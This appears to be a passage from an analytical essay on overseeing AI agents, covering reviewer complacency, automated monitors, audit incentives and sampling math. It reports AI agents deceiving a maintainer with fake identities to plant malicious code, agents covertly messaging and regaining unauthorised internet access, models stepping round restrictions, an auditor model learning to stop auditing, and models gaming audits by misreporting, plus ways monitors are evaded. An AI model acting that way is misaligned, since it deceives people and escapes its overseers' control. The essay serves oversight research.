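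A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came right after a task that had failed its tests, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Complacency would explain this if a single success were enough to restore trust in the agent.

But the 9% comes from only six people, each of whom encountered the defect at most twice. It is also suspiciously low, because participants overall fixed about 40% of silent defects, whether these came before or after the visible failure in the same round. If the effect of a failure simply wore off, detection should have fallen back to about that rate. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, though the difference between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Dissanayake and colleagues call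 the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

The participants had little at stake in this study too, and one said he or she would have checked more in a high-stakes task. But other conditions favored catching errors, since participants had plenty of time, knew that the tests were incomplete, and worked with an agent whose code was wrong in two tasks out of three. Reviewers would probably be less suspicious of an agent that is almost always right. The study's 39% is not comparable with the 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands, because this study measured whether people find subtle errors in finished work.

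### Whether agents erode their overseers' skills

Complacency and fatigue affect whether people use the skills they have. Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with agents also erodes those skills, or as they put it, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has four steps:

1. An agent does work that its user would otherwise have done, so the user gets less practice and follows the work less closely.
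2. The user becomes worse at recognising mistakes and at taking over when something fails.
3. The user relies on signs that are easy to check, such as a fluent explanation or a passed test.
4. Developers treat the user's approvals as evidence of good work and train later agents on them, which rewards agents for producing whatever a tired reviewer will approve.

If this is right, d falls the longer an overseer relies on the agent. If d fell from 80% to 40%, the break-even rate in the earlier example would double from 0.25% to 0.5%. Checks would seem less worthwhile, so the overseer would check less often and their skills would decline further. Each check would also take longer, since people need more time to understand work they no longer do themselves. The overseer could then have a good economic reason to stop checking even if the agent were no safer than before.

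Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in several fields that link sustained use of AI to weaker skills and less critical thinking. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Most of this evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, rather than people whose job is to check it, and brain connectivity during essay writing is a very indirect measure of the ability to spot a dangerous command.

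Mitchell and colleagues base the third step on studies of actual oversight. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These studies show people using shortcuts, but don't show that those people had checked more thoroughly before. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop in the fourth step as a potential risk, not as something researchers have observed from start to finish.

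In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, which supports the idea that overseers need to be good at the underlying work. People with more experience of AI agents did neither better nor worse than the others, though they might have done worse if agents had badly eroded their skills. But the study had only 36 participants, who reported their own experience, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Good programmers may also be more likely to use agents, which could hide a loss of skill. A convincing test would have to measure the same overseers repeatedly over months or years.

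Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents change. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did improve after seeing their mistakes, which suggests that people can adapt when they get feedback. But someone who approves a harmful action may never find out, and so may never get that feedback.

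Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs would help, but warn that a tired user may not read them and that a convincing explanation can increase misplaced trust. They therefore also recommend that agents present related actions together for a single review, and that employers rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly work without AI. Grouping actions would reduce the number of prompts and give the user more context for each decision. The high rejection rate for plans makes grouping promising, but does not show that people would then find more dangerous actions.

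### The student who stopped an agent's attack

People can sometimes catch an agent that is trying to deceive them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave agents a simulated computer network to break into. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

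SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting, identifies the first person to raise the alarm as an outsider, Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas. He warned the maintainer that the proposed change would install malware. The agent altered the code, argued with him in public and used a second account to support its own case. Demir, who did not know he was arguing with an AI agent, began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that he had been right. The maintainer closed the request.

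Demir's check differed from a permission prompt in almost every way. He was examining one contribution, not the latest of several hundred, and the account that submitted it had not earned his trust through months of good work. When the agent challenged his judgement, he ran the code to get evidence, which many participants in *Looks Fine to Me* never did. He also had an AI model to help him.

The case shows that human review can work against a capable agent, but a single success cannot show how often it does. Nobody knows how many maintainers would have accepted the code, or whether this one would have refused it without Demir's warning. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI's own staff discovered it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual network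 traffic. According to SC Media, AISI is now adding language-model monitoring that runs alongside its evaluations.

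## Automated monitors

A program that checks an AI system's actions isn't affected by boredom or competing work. The classifier that Anthropic compared with 1,053 testers blocked the same share of dangerous commands late in a session as early on. Automated monitoring therefore looks like a way to avoid the verifier's dilemma.

Automated monitoring still depends on people. If violations are rare, training can teach the monitor to stay silent, the operator can save money by running it on fewer actions, and the people who receive its alerts may stop reading them.

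### Whether rarity affects a program

People miss rare targets largely because they learn to expect none. A program that judges each action separately keeps no record of the last 10,000 harmless ones, so information that violations are rare can come only from its training, its instructions or the text it is given.

Telling a language model how common something is does have some effect on its judgments. *Represented but misread* (2026) had language models judge whether a person or an AI had written a text, and told them what share of the texts came from an AI. Raising that share from 20% to 80% should raise an ideal judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that a text is AI-written) by ln 16, or 2.77. With one wording of the prompt, Gemma 3 12B shifted by 0.50 and Qwen3 8B by 1.40. Both were base models, not yet trained to act as assistants. If monitors behave similarly, telling them that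 violations are rare will make them less likely to report one, but the effect will be smaller than it should be.

Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, tested the effect of the surrounding text. Three small open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, repeated a simple task using a software tool that occasionally returned an invalid result. The tool's failure rate ranged from 1 in 5 to 1 in 10,000. Each run had at most 50 trials, so the tool produced no random failures at the three lowest rates. Mao then inserted one failure into each of these runs and told the model about a long series of earlier successes.

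When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations were longest at a failure rate of 5%, averaging 28 words, and averaged 17 to 19 words at the three lowest rates. But individual replies varied so much in length that a statistical test on 210 failures found no significant trend. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that rarity itself made the models less attentive.

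It did find that the models often described the fault correctly, for example by noting an invalid checksum (a code that reveals corrupted data), but then concluded that nothing unusual had happened. When the models had to explain the result immediately, without being told it was a failure, Qwen called it normal in two of three cases, while Llama called it unusual in two of three. When the prompt told them that a failure had occurred, all three models called it unusual every time. These are tiny samples from models much weaker than the ones AI developers use, and the models were doing the task rather than monitoring it. Still, the results suggest that a monitor can repeat the decisive line of a log in its summary without raising an alert.

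Larger systems of agents also fail to use evidence of errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs in which several agents worked together. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample leaves out runs in which an agent noticed the problem and fixed it, so these figures overstate how often agents ignore such evidence.

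Long sessions can cause monitors more trouble than rare violations. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results did not predict the drop. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model that judged other agents' runs had an early-intervention rate of 71% on runs of 3 to 8 steps, but 47% on runs of 15 to 20 steps. The judge did slightly worse when shown the whole history instead of the last five steps, apparently because irrelevant early steps diluted the signal.

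The amount of text causes this decline, which resembles a vigilance decrement but does not depend on time on watch. An operator can therefore counter it by showing the monitor less. Anthropic gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions but leaves out the agent's explanations and the output of its tools. Adding those made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's instructions. The short input may be one reason its detection rate stays flat over a session.

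### How good behaviour removes the reward for auditing

A monitor that keeps learning while in use can also learn to stop checking. Agarwal and colleagues analyse this problem in a version of the inspection game played by two models in training. A *solver* answers a question, and an *auditor* decides whether to challenge the answer. If it does, a more thorough procedure gives a verdict, which in the simplest version is always right.

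The solver receives r_A if its answer passes or nobody challenges it, and a smaller amount, r_M, if the verdict goes against it. The solver also gains Ω from a bad answer, because ordinary training can favour a plausible wrong answer over admitting doubt. The auditor receives r_catch for challenging a bad answer and loses r_fp for challenging a good one. It also loses r_audit with every challenge.

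If a share p_align of the answers is good, the auditor's average payoff from a challenge is

(1 − p_align) × r_catch − p_align × r_fp − r_audit.

The payoff falls as the solver improves. It reaches zero, so that the auditor is indifferent between challenging and staying silent, when

p_align* = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp).

The solver is indifferent between good and bad answers when the auditor challenges a share

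p_audit* = Ω/(r_A − r_M).

Suppose the auditor gains 10 points for catching a bad answer, loses 1 for each challenge, and loses another 1 if the challenged answer was good. If half of the answers are bad, it gains an average of 3.5 points per challenge. At the equilibrium, 82% of the answers are good and the average gain is zero. If 99% are good, it loses an average of 1.89 points per challenge and none by staying silent, so training makes silence more likely.

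Increasing the auditor's reward for catching bad answers only postpones the problem, as it does with blockchain verifiers. The auditor would also rarely earn the reward, because if 99.9% of answers are good, a training batch of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing a bad one.

If the solver makes honest mistakes or the verdicts are sometimes wrong, however, the auditor may collect enough rewards to keep challenging every answer, even from a solver that always tries to answer well. Agarwal and colleagues still consider this undesirable because the challenges use resources.

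They propose continually changing the rewards. A controller tries different reward schemes, measures how the two models behave under each, and increasingly picks the ones that work. The goal is a solver that answers well and an auditor that seldom needs to challenge it. In their analysis, no fixed set of rewards makes that combination stable when bad answers bring a gain, but the models adjust gradually, so a controller might keep them close to it.

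### What happened to the auditor

Agarwal and colleagues tested this on programming tasks, using a 7-billion-parameter coding model as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined the task. The auditor then wrote a single test that a faulty program should fail, or declined to write one. The benchmark's own tests determined whether the program was correct. The team trained each version once, for 80 rounds.

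With adaptive rewards, the share of wrong answers on 200 tasks kept out of training fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. It ended at 59.8% and 60.8% with two fixed reward schemes, and at 62.2% with a solver trained without an auditor.

Part of the improvement came from the solver declining more tasks. It chose these fairly well. When the researchers forced it to answer the tasks it had declined, it failed 86% of the time, compared with 58% when they forced it to answer every task. But a low share of wrong answers can be misleading. In a separate run, a solver that earned a small reward for declining gave wrong answers to only 1% of all tasks because it had learned to decline 97.5% of them.

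On 400 programming-contest tasks from another benchmark, the solver trained with adaptive rewards again gave fewer wrong answers than one trained under a fixed scheme (57% compared with 84%), but it also solved fewer tasks. Its overall score, which gives a little credit for declining and much more for a correct answer, was lower than that of the original, untrained model.

The appendices show that auditing did collapse under the other fixed scheme. Partway through training, the auditor declined to write a test 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues explain this as the verifier's dilemma, in which the auditor no longer had enough reason to look for faults once correct answers became common.

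The numbers only partly support that explanation, because about 60% of the solver's responses on the held-out tasks were still wrong at the end of training. The reward scheme may be another cause. The auditor earned 1 for catching a fault, but lost 0.15 for a test that missed one, usually 1 for a test that a correct program failed, and 2 for an invalid test. Declining carried no penalty, even when the program was faulty, so an auditor that wrote poor tests would have scored best by declining, however the solver behaved.

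Under the fixed scheme in which auditing survived, the auditor earned nothing for declining and 1 for a test that a correct program passed, so it had a reason to keep working whether or not it found anything. This kept it active but hardly improved the solver.

The experiment shows that training can teach an auditor to stop auditing. More than a quarter of responses were still wrong in the most successful run, so errors were not rare, and the experiment does not show that rare violations cause auditors to stop or that adaptive rewards prevent this when violations are rare. Most of that run's improvement seems to have come from the solver. When the researchers paired solvers and auditors from different stages of training, later solvers did better, but auditors from about a quarter of the way through did at least as well as the final ones.

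Many monitors in use no longer learn, so the verifier's dilemma doesn't affect them. It could affect their next versions if developers train those on ordinary logs and reward them for accuracy. If one action in 10,000 is a violation, a monitor that approves everything is right 99.99% of the time.

### How operators thin out monitoring

Once built, a monitor checks whatever its operator gives it, so the operator is the one tempted to save on checks. The operator can leave the monitor on but run it on only a sample of actions or exempt whole categories, which lowers p, the chance of a check. The operator can also use a cheaper model or raise the threshold for alerts, which lowers d, the chance that a check detects a violation.

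The effects of these savings on detection multiply. Suppose a monitor checks every action and detects 89% of violations. The operator then exempts half of the actions as routine, samples half of the rest, and switches to a cheaper model that detects 70%. No single decision looks drastic, but if violations are spread evenly across actions, the chance of catching one falls from 89% to 17.5%.

Reducing monitoring can save enough computing power to be tempting. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports on a system that OpenAI introduced in 2026. If monitoring adds 20% to the computing power that the work itself needs, halving that addition would let the same hardware do about 9% more work.

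The amount of work to monitor is also growing quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use, measured at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month. After six months of such growth, a fixed monitoring budget that covered everything at the start would cover about 1.6% of the work. The budget would have to double every month to keep p constant.

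AI developers make some of these savings openly, often for good reasons. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code never sends certain actions to the classifier, including reading files and editing files inside the user's project. Reading changes nothing, and users can review and undo edits through version control. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is still supposed to judge what the script does. Exempting actions with a small L follows the break-even rule, but it relies on the operator having judged L correctly.

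The remaining actions go through a fast filter that gives a one-word answer, and only those it flags get a slower review, in which the model reasons before deciding. Because the review covers only flagged actions, it can reduce false alarms or add misses, but it can't catch anything the filter missed. Anthropic measured the review's effect on both false alarms and misses.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Simulated data thefts missed |
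|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast filter alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| **Filter followed by review** | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The review removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. Anthropic had only 52 real overreaching actions to test, so the miss rates in that column are rough. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

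Users can also reduce monitoring. Many had written broad standing rules to avoid permission prompts. Those rules would also let commands skip the classifier, so Anthropic made auto mode ignore them. Anthropic also stopped charging most individual and team subscribers for the computing power the classifier uses, which gives them one less reason to turn the checks off.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of the company's internal monitoring: probes that read a model's internal activity, a reviewer model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation, and finally a human response. The more resource-intensive layers presumably check only a small share of the activity. If so, the least resource-intensive layer largely determines what the system can catch.

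Finding out how much a monitoring system covers can be surprisingly difficult. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise by two employees of AI safety organisations, one from METR and one from Redwood Research. One of its main aims was to estimate the share of agent activity that OpenAI monitored. The two had access to the company's internal code and documents, and interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. They also looked at whether agents could disable or get round the monitoring, and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI was already changing the system, so the findings apply to the version in use on or before 21 July.

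Monitoring that uses fewer resources can also miss violations that no single action reveals. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods and, in internal use, sometimes got round restrictions through a series of steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole course of its work. In replays of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

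Rereading the entire history after every action can be expensive. Over 200 actions, a monitor that does this reads 20,100 actions, counting repeats, instead of the 200 it would read if it looked at each action once. It can avoid much of that work by storing earlier results. The findings in *StepShield* also suggest that a longer history can make a monitor less accurate, so the operator may pay more for a worse check unless the monitor handles long texts well.

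### When most alerts are false

Suppose an operator forgoes all these savings and runs a good monitor on every action. Out of a million actions, 100 are violations. The monitor detects 89% of violations and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions. It then raises 89 real alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.9% of its alerts are real.

Most of the monitor's alerts are false because violations are so rare. If 1% of actions were violations, the same monitor would be right in 47% of its alerts. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites earlier work that distinguishes the share of alerts that are real, which depends on prevalence, from the curve that plots a detector's hits against its false alarms, which does not. A developer can therefore measure both of a monitor's error rates correctly on a balanced set of examples and still be unprepared for the share of its alerts that are false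 in use.

The next table applies different error rates to the same million actions. The middle two rows use Anthropic's figures for its filter and review.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Violations caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 1% | 89 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 93.4% | 8.5% | 93 | 84,992 | 0.1% |
| 83% | 0.4% | 83 | 4,000 | 2.0% |
| 89% | 0.01% | 89 | 100 | 47% |

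If about 1 in 10,000 actions is a violation, a monitor that detects every violation but has a 1% false alarm rate would produce alerts that are correct only about 1% of the time. When violations are this rare, the false alarm rate matters far more to the person reading the alerts than the detection rate does.

If a person spends five minutes on each of the 10,088 alerts, reviewing them takes about 840 hours, or more than nine hours for every real violation among them. At the earlier figure of 50 per false alarm, investigating all the alerts costs about 500,000. If each violation costs 1,000, the total damage is at most 100,000, so the operator would do better to ignore the alerts, even if the monitor were free. Investigating them is worthwhile only if each violation costs more than about 5,600.

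The monitor still helps a great deal, because nobody could read a million actions and it raises the prevalence of violations from 0.01% among all actions to 0.9% among alerts. But 0.9% is well within the range in which people miss many targets. The radiologists in ordinary screening missed about 30% of cancers, and a reviewer who did as well would recognise 62 of the 89 violations. The ideal observer in the earlier example, which weighed misses and false alarms equally, would recognise about 9.

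The reviewer's task may also be harder than these comparisons suggest. The monitor has already removed the obviously harmless actions, so the harmless ones that reach the reviewer look suspicious. Telling these apart from real violations takes more skill than sorting ordinary actions would. An explanation with each alert could help, if it is correct.

People who receive mostly false alerts pay less attention to each one, which computer security teams and hospitals call *alert fatigue*. The testers who answered Claude Code's permission prompts showed a similar decline over a session. But a high dismissal rate, like a high approval rate, doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because a careful reviewer of the 10,088 alerts would dismiss 99% of them.

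People can just as easily misread a monitor's alerts as a sign that it works. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that auto mode blocked an action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, and calls this evidence that auto mode's classifier is "doing real work". But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block. Gusto's figure could therefore occur even if the classifier caught nothing dangerous. One engineer there did say that the blocks he saw made sense, which is better evidence than the rate.

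An operator can reduce the burden by sending fewer alerts to people. When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. It involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm then usually requires one more attempt by the agent instead of a person's attention.

This works well for an agent that accepts the correction, but it gives a reckless agent more chances. If an agent kept trying equally dangerous alternatives, and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, the agent would have a 43% chance of getting one through before the third block. In reality the attempts would not be independent, and the classifier might recognise all of them for the same reason. An agent that deliberately avoided detection could do better than chance. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company,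 to test the classifier with simulated attacks, and used some of the results to improve it. The miss rate on all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Operators can also raise the threshold for alerts. OpenAI's monitor for long-running work can pause a session and ask the user to review it, and the user can let the model continue if the alarm was false. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI says it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. That is possible if the monitor has become better at telling violations from harmless actions. Raising the threshold alone would also have reduced interruptions, but the monitor would have missed more violations, and users would have noticed only that they were interrupted less.

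A real warning can reach a person and still fail if that person doesn't understand it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The campaign group Not For Private Gain reports in its *sept 2026 update* (2026) that an OpenAI team had noticed as early as May that agents on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised message board, but nobody understood the significance at the time. After the service hosting the board crashed, OpenAI rebuilt it and the board disappeared. The agents went on to regain unauthorised access to the internet.

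## How much to sample, and when

An overseer who cannot check every action has to choose how many to check, which ones, and when. The right choice depends heavily on whether the checks are meant to measure how often violations happen, deter the system from committing them, or stop a particular violation before it does damage.

The table below uses the earlier figures, in which a check detects 80% of violations, and the system gains 10 from a successful violation and loses 90 from a detected one.

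| Aim | Checks needed among 100,000 actions | Checks needed among 10 million actions |
|---|---|---|
| Show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of actions are violations | About 3,750 | About 3,750 |
| Deter violations | Just over 12,500 | Just over 1.25 million |
| Have a 50% chance of stopping one particular act | 62,500 | 6.25 million |

The first row assumes that no check finds a violation. The number of checks needed to measure a violation rate barely depends on the total number of actions. Deterring or stopping violations requires checking a certain share of all actions, because success depends on the chance that the violation itself is checked.

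### Estimating the violation rate

A check of a randomly chosen action finds a violation with probability qd. If the checks are independent, n of them all find nothing with probability (1 − qd)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one detection is

1 − (1 − qd)ⁿ.

Suppose that one action in 10,000 is a violation and d is 80%. A thousand checks then have less than an 8% chance of finding anything. For a 95% chance, (1 − qd)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05. When qd is small, (1 − qd)ⁿ is very close to e^(−nqd), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so

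n ≈ 3/(qd).

That comes to 37,500 checks. At a cost of 2 each, the overseer spends 75,000 and finds three violations on average.

The same formula also gives an upper limit on the violation rate when checks find nothing. If the rate were above 3/(nd), n checks would have had less than a 5% chance of finding nothing. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 perfect checks, the limit is about 0.1%, and with d at 80% it is 0.125%. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) uses a slightly stricter limit, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or 0.12% for 3,000 perfect checks.

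A clean record puts an upper limit only on the product of q, the violation rate, and d, the chance that a reviewer catches a violation. If reviewers were as inattentive as the testers who rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands, 3,000 clean checks would show only that the violation rate was below about 0.74%. An overseer who doesn't know d can't tell whether the record is clean because the system behaved well or because reviewers missed its violations. The limit also assumes that the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking.

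An ordinary 95% limit also assumes that the overseer chose the number of checks in advance. Someone who recalculates the limit after every batch, and stops as soon as it looks low enough, will be wrong more than 5% of the time. "Anytime-valid" limits hold at every possible stopping point, but they are wider. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses such a limit for a different quantity, the combined probability of all the types of failure that testing has not yet found. Its test made 1,000 random draws of 3,000 coding sessions each from a set of 4,961. The limit could be checked against the true figure each time because the failure type of every session was already known, which would not be the case for an overseer of a new system.

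Even a very large sample can leave a rare rate uncertain. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a direct count of 8 failures in 100,000 runs of one task. The exact 95% interval for that count runs from about 3.5 to 15.8 failures per 100,000, so its upper end is more than four times its lower end. Anthropic found break-ins at a rate of one per 120 million transcripts. At that rate, an overseer would have to read about 360 million random transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing one.

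Developers who can rerun a model can use methods that need fewer samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have a model begin many responses, then use signals from inside the model to periodically shift the sampling budget to the beginnings that seem likeliest to end in the failure. Methods of this kind weight each continuation so that the extra sampling of dangerous beginnings does not inflate the estimate. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar (2026) searches the model's internal activity instead of its inputs for failures whose probabilities are "far too small for random sampling". Part of the problem with such rare failures is that many estimates come out as exactly zero, which makes methods hard to compare.

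These techniques estimate how likely a failure is under conditions the developer has chosen. They can't replace a sample of real work, because the violation rate in use also depends on what people ask the system to do.

### Stopping one particular act

An overseer who checks a random 5% of actions, and whose checks catch 80% of the harmful acts they examine (d = 80%), has a 4% chance of stopping any single harmful act.

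The odds are much better against a scheme with many steps. If a plan takes 20 steps and a check could recognise any of them as a violation, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.96²⁰ = 56%.

This holds only if the overseer samples individual steps. Suppose all 20 steps happen in one session, and the overseer instead picks 5% of sessions and reads each from start to finish. The overseer still checks the same number of actions on average, but the chance of catching the scheme can't exceed 5%, because 95% of the time nobody opens that session. Sampling individual steps can also fail, because d for a single step may be close to zero if each step looks acceptable by itself, as with OpenAI's long-running model.

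Timing also matters. If the last of the 20 steps does the damage, a check that catches only that step must run before the step takes effect. The chance of catching the scheme within its first ten steps is 34%.

The overseer has only one chance to stop an irreversible act, such as deleting the only copy of a database. If the act would cost 10 million, a 5% sample lowers the expected loss from an attempt only to 9.6 million. Checking every action still leaves an expected loss of 2 million, because the check misses one violation in five. The overseer therefore has to check every action of the dangerous kind before it runs, rather than a sample, with d as high as possible, or make the action impossible.

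*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested the second option in a simulated town where ten AI agents could talk, work, vote, steal, fight and set fire to buildings. In some runs, software refused every use of the tools for committing crimes. It blocked 341 attempts in 18 runs, and no crime took place. This works when the forbidden action can be specified in advance. A ban on starting fires is easy to enforce in a simulation with a tool for starting fires, but no such rule would have identified the false homicide tip, which Claude sent through an ordinary web form.

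Sampling can still help indirectly against an irreversible act. If the tendency behind the act also produces smaller violations, the overseer may find one of those first. With twenty smaller violations, a 5% sample would have the same 56% chance of providing a warning.

### Which actions to check

The simplest plan is a *uniform random sample*, in which every action is equally likely to be checked. A *stratified* sample divides the actions into groups and fixes how many to check in each. A *risk-weighted* sample is more likely to include actions that look riskier.

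Suppose a system takes 100,000 actions, of which 10,000 look risky because they send data outside the company or change live systems. The risky group contains 90 violations, and the 90,000 routine actions contain 10. The overseer can check at most 5,000 actions, and d is 80%.

| Plan | Checks of risky actions | Checks of routine actions | Violations caught on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 500 | 4,500 | 4.0 |
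| Stratified, split evenly | 2,500 | 2,500 | 18.2 |
| Risk-weighted, with 10% kept for routine actions | 4,500 | 500 | 32.4 |
| Risky actions only | 5,000 | 0 | 36.0 |

Concentrating on the risky actions catches nine times as many violations as a uniform sample. The last plan catches the most, but it is a bad choice because the overseer would never find out if the routine group stopped being safe. If 1% of routine actions became violations, there would be 900 of them, ten times as many as in the risky group. The 500 routine checks would have a 98% chance of finding at least one, but using those checks on routine actions means catching an average of 3.6 fewer violations in the risky group.

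The risk score may also be wrong from the start, and an overseer who checks only what scores highly gets no evidence of that. People who see only an automated monitor's alerts have the same problem. Agarwal and colleagues include a hidden random review of outputs that their auditor did not flag, so that reviewers can find errors it missed. Such a review can detect a bad failure in a monitor, but not a slight decline. In the earlier example, the monitor flagged 89 of 100 violations among a million actions and left 11 among the roughly 990,000 it passed. Reviewers with a d of 80% would need about 337,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

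Risk weighting has a further problem when a system adjusts to checking and can influence its own risk score. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case of this. A language model answers a question and reports, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each part of the question influenced the answer. A verifier can test the report by altering one part and seeing whether the answer changes, but has the resources to test only some parts. The model can influence which parts are tested if the verifier follows the obvious plan of testing mostly those the model called important.

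Under that plan, a part reported as 0 is never tested. Each test penalises the model for any gap between its report and the measured influence, and even an honest report leaves a small gap because the measurement is noisy. The model therefore scores best by reporting that nothing influenced it. A simulated agent that always maximised its score reported 36.9% of the influential parts as having no influence, but it reported all of them truthfully when the choice of tests did not depend on the report. Choosing 10% of the tests at random, without adding any, made about 98% of reports truthful. The formal proof compares honesty only with hiding everything, while the simulations cover the cases in between.

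The 10% figure comes from that particular set of penalties, so it isn't a general recommendation. In the table above, 10% of the budget covers only 0.56% of routine actions, but deterring a violation there would require checking more than 12.5% of them. Those checks would probably reveal a system that had moved its violations into routine work, but they would not deter it from doing so.

To deter violations, the overseer has to base each group's checking rate on how much a violation would gain, which may have little to do with how many violations the group has had. With the penalty at 90, a violation that gains 10 requires a rate of 12.5%, and one that gains 30 requires 31.25%. Checking both at 12.5% would leave the second with an average payoff of 18. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* solves this problem for people who may lie to obtain a benefit, such as applicants for US income support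 who understate their savings. In its model, everyone who lies picks the false claim with the highest payoff after the expected penalty. A good policy therefore checks the most attractive claims often enough that faking them is no more profitable than other lies, and does not check claims that no one would gain by faking. Under the paper's assumptions, an agency does no better by adapting its checking rates to the claims it receives than by fixing them in advance.

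An overseer may also have to choose between kinds of check. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes a scheduler that audits AI agents within a fixed budget. Each kind of check has a cost and a strength, which works like d, and the scheduler looks for the combination within the budget that has the highest chance of at least one check succeeding. Three checks that each cost 3 and detect half of all violations would together detect 87.5%, while a single check with the same total cost of 9 might detect 80%. The formula assumes that the checks miss violations independently of one another, which does not always hold. In Anthropic's experiment, the human testers caught hardly any of the commands that the classifier missed.

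The scheduler also assigns its audits at random. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* treats a predictable audit as equivalent to no audit when an agent is trying to game it, because the agent only needs to be honest about the claims it expects someone to check.

### When to check

The mathematician Melvin Dresher studied how to spread a few inspections over many periods. In the smallest interesting case, an inspector has one inspection for three periods, and the other party wants to commit one violation. The other party gains 1 if the violation succeeds and loses 1 if the inspector catches it. An inspection always catches a violation committed in the same period, and the other party sees when the inspection happens.

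Any fixed date fails, because the violator picks another one. Choosing each period with equal probability also has a flaw. Two times out of three, the inspection takes place in the first or second period, and a patient violator can then act in complete safety. The best plan holds the inspection back more often:

1. Inspect in the first period with probability 1/4.
2. If the inspection is still unused, inspect in the second period with probability 1/3.
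3. If it is still unused, inspect in the third period.

Overall, the inspection falls in the first period 25% of the time, in the second 25%, and in the third 50%. Violating at once gains 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average. Waiting for the inspection to pass before violating gains the same on average, because half of the time the inspection comes in the third period, too late to violate afterwards.

| Inspector's plan | Does the violator see the inspection? | Violator's best average gain |
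|---|---|---|
| A fixed, known period | Yes | 1 |
| Equal chance for each period | Yes | 0.67 |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | Yes | 0.5 |
| Equal chance for each period | No | 0.33 |

The last row follows from the same payoffs. A violator who can't tell whether the inspection has already happened gains nothing by waiting, and an even spread works best. For AI oversight, hiding how much of the checking budget remains can therefore help more than a cleverer schedule.

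Von Stengel gives a general formula for visible inspections. With n periods and m inspections left, and with the gain and the loss equal, the chance of inspecting now should be

s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m),

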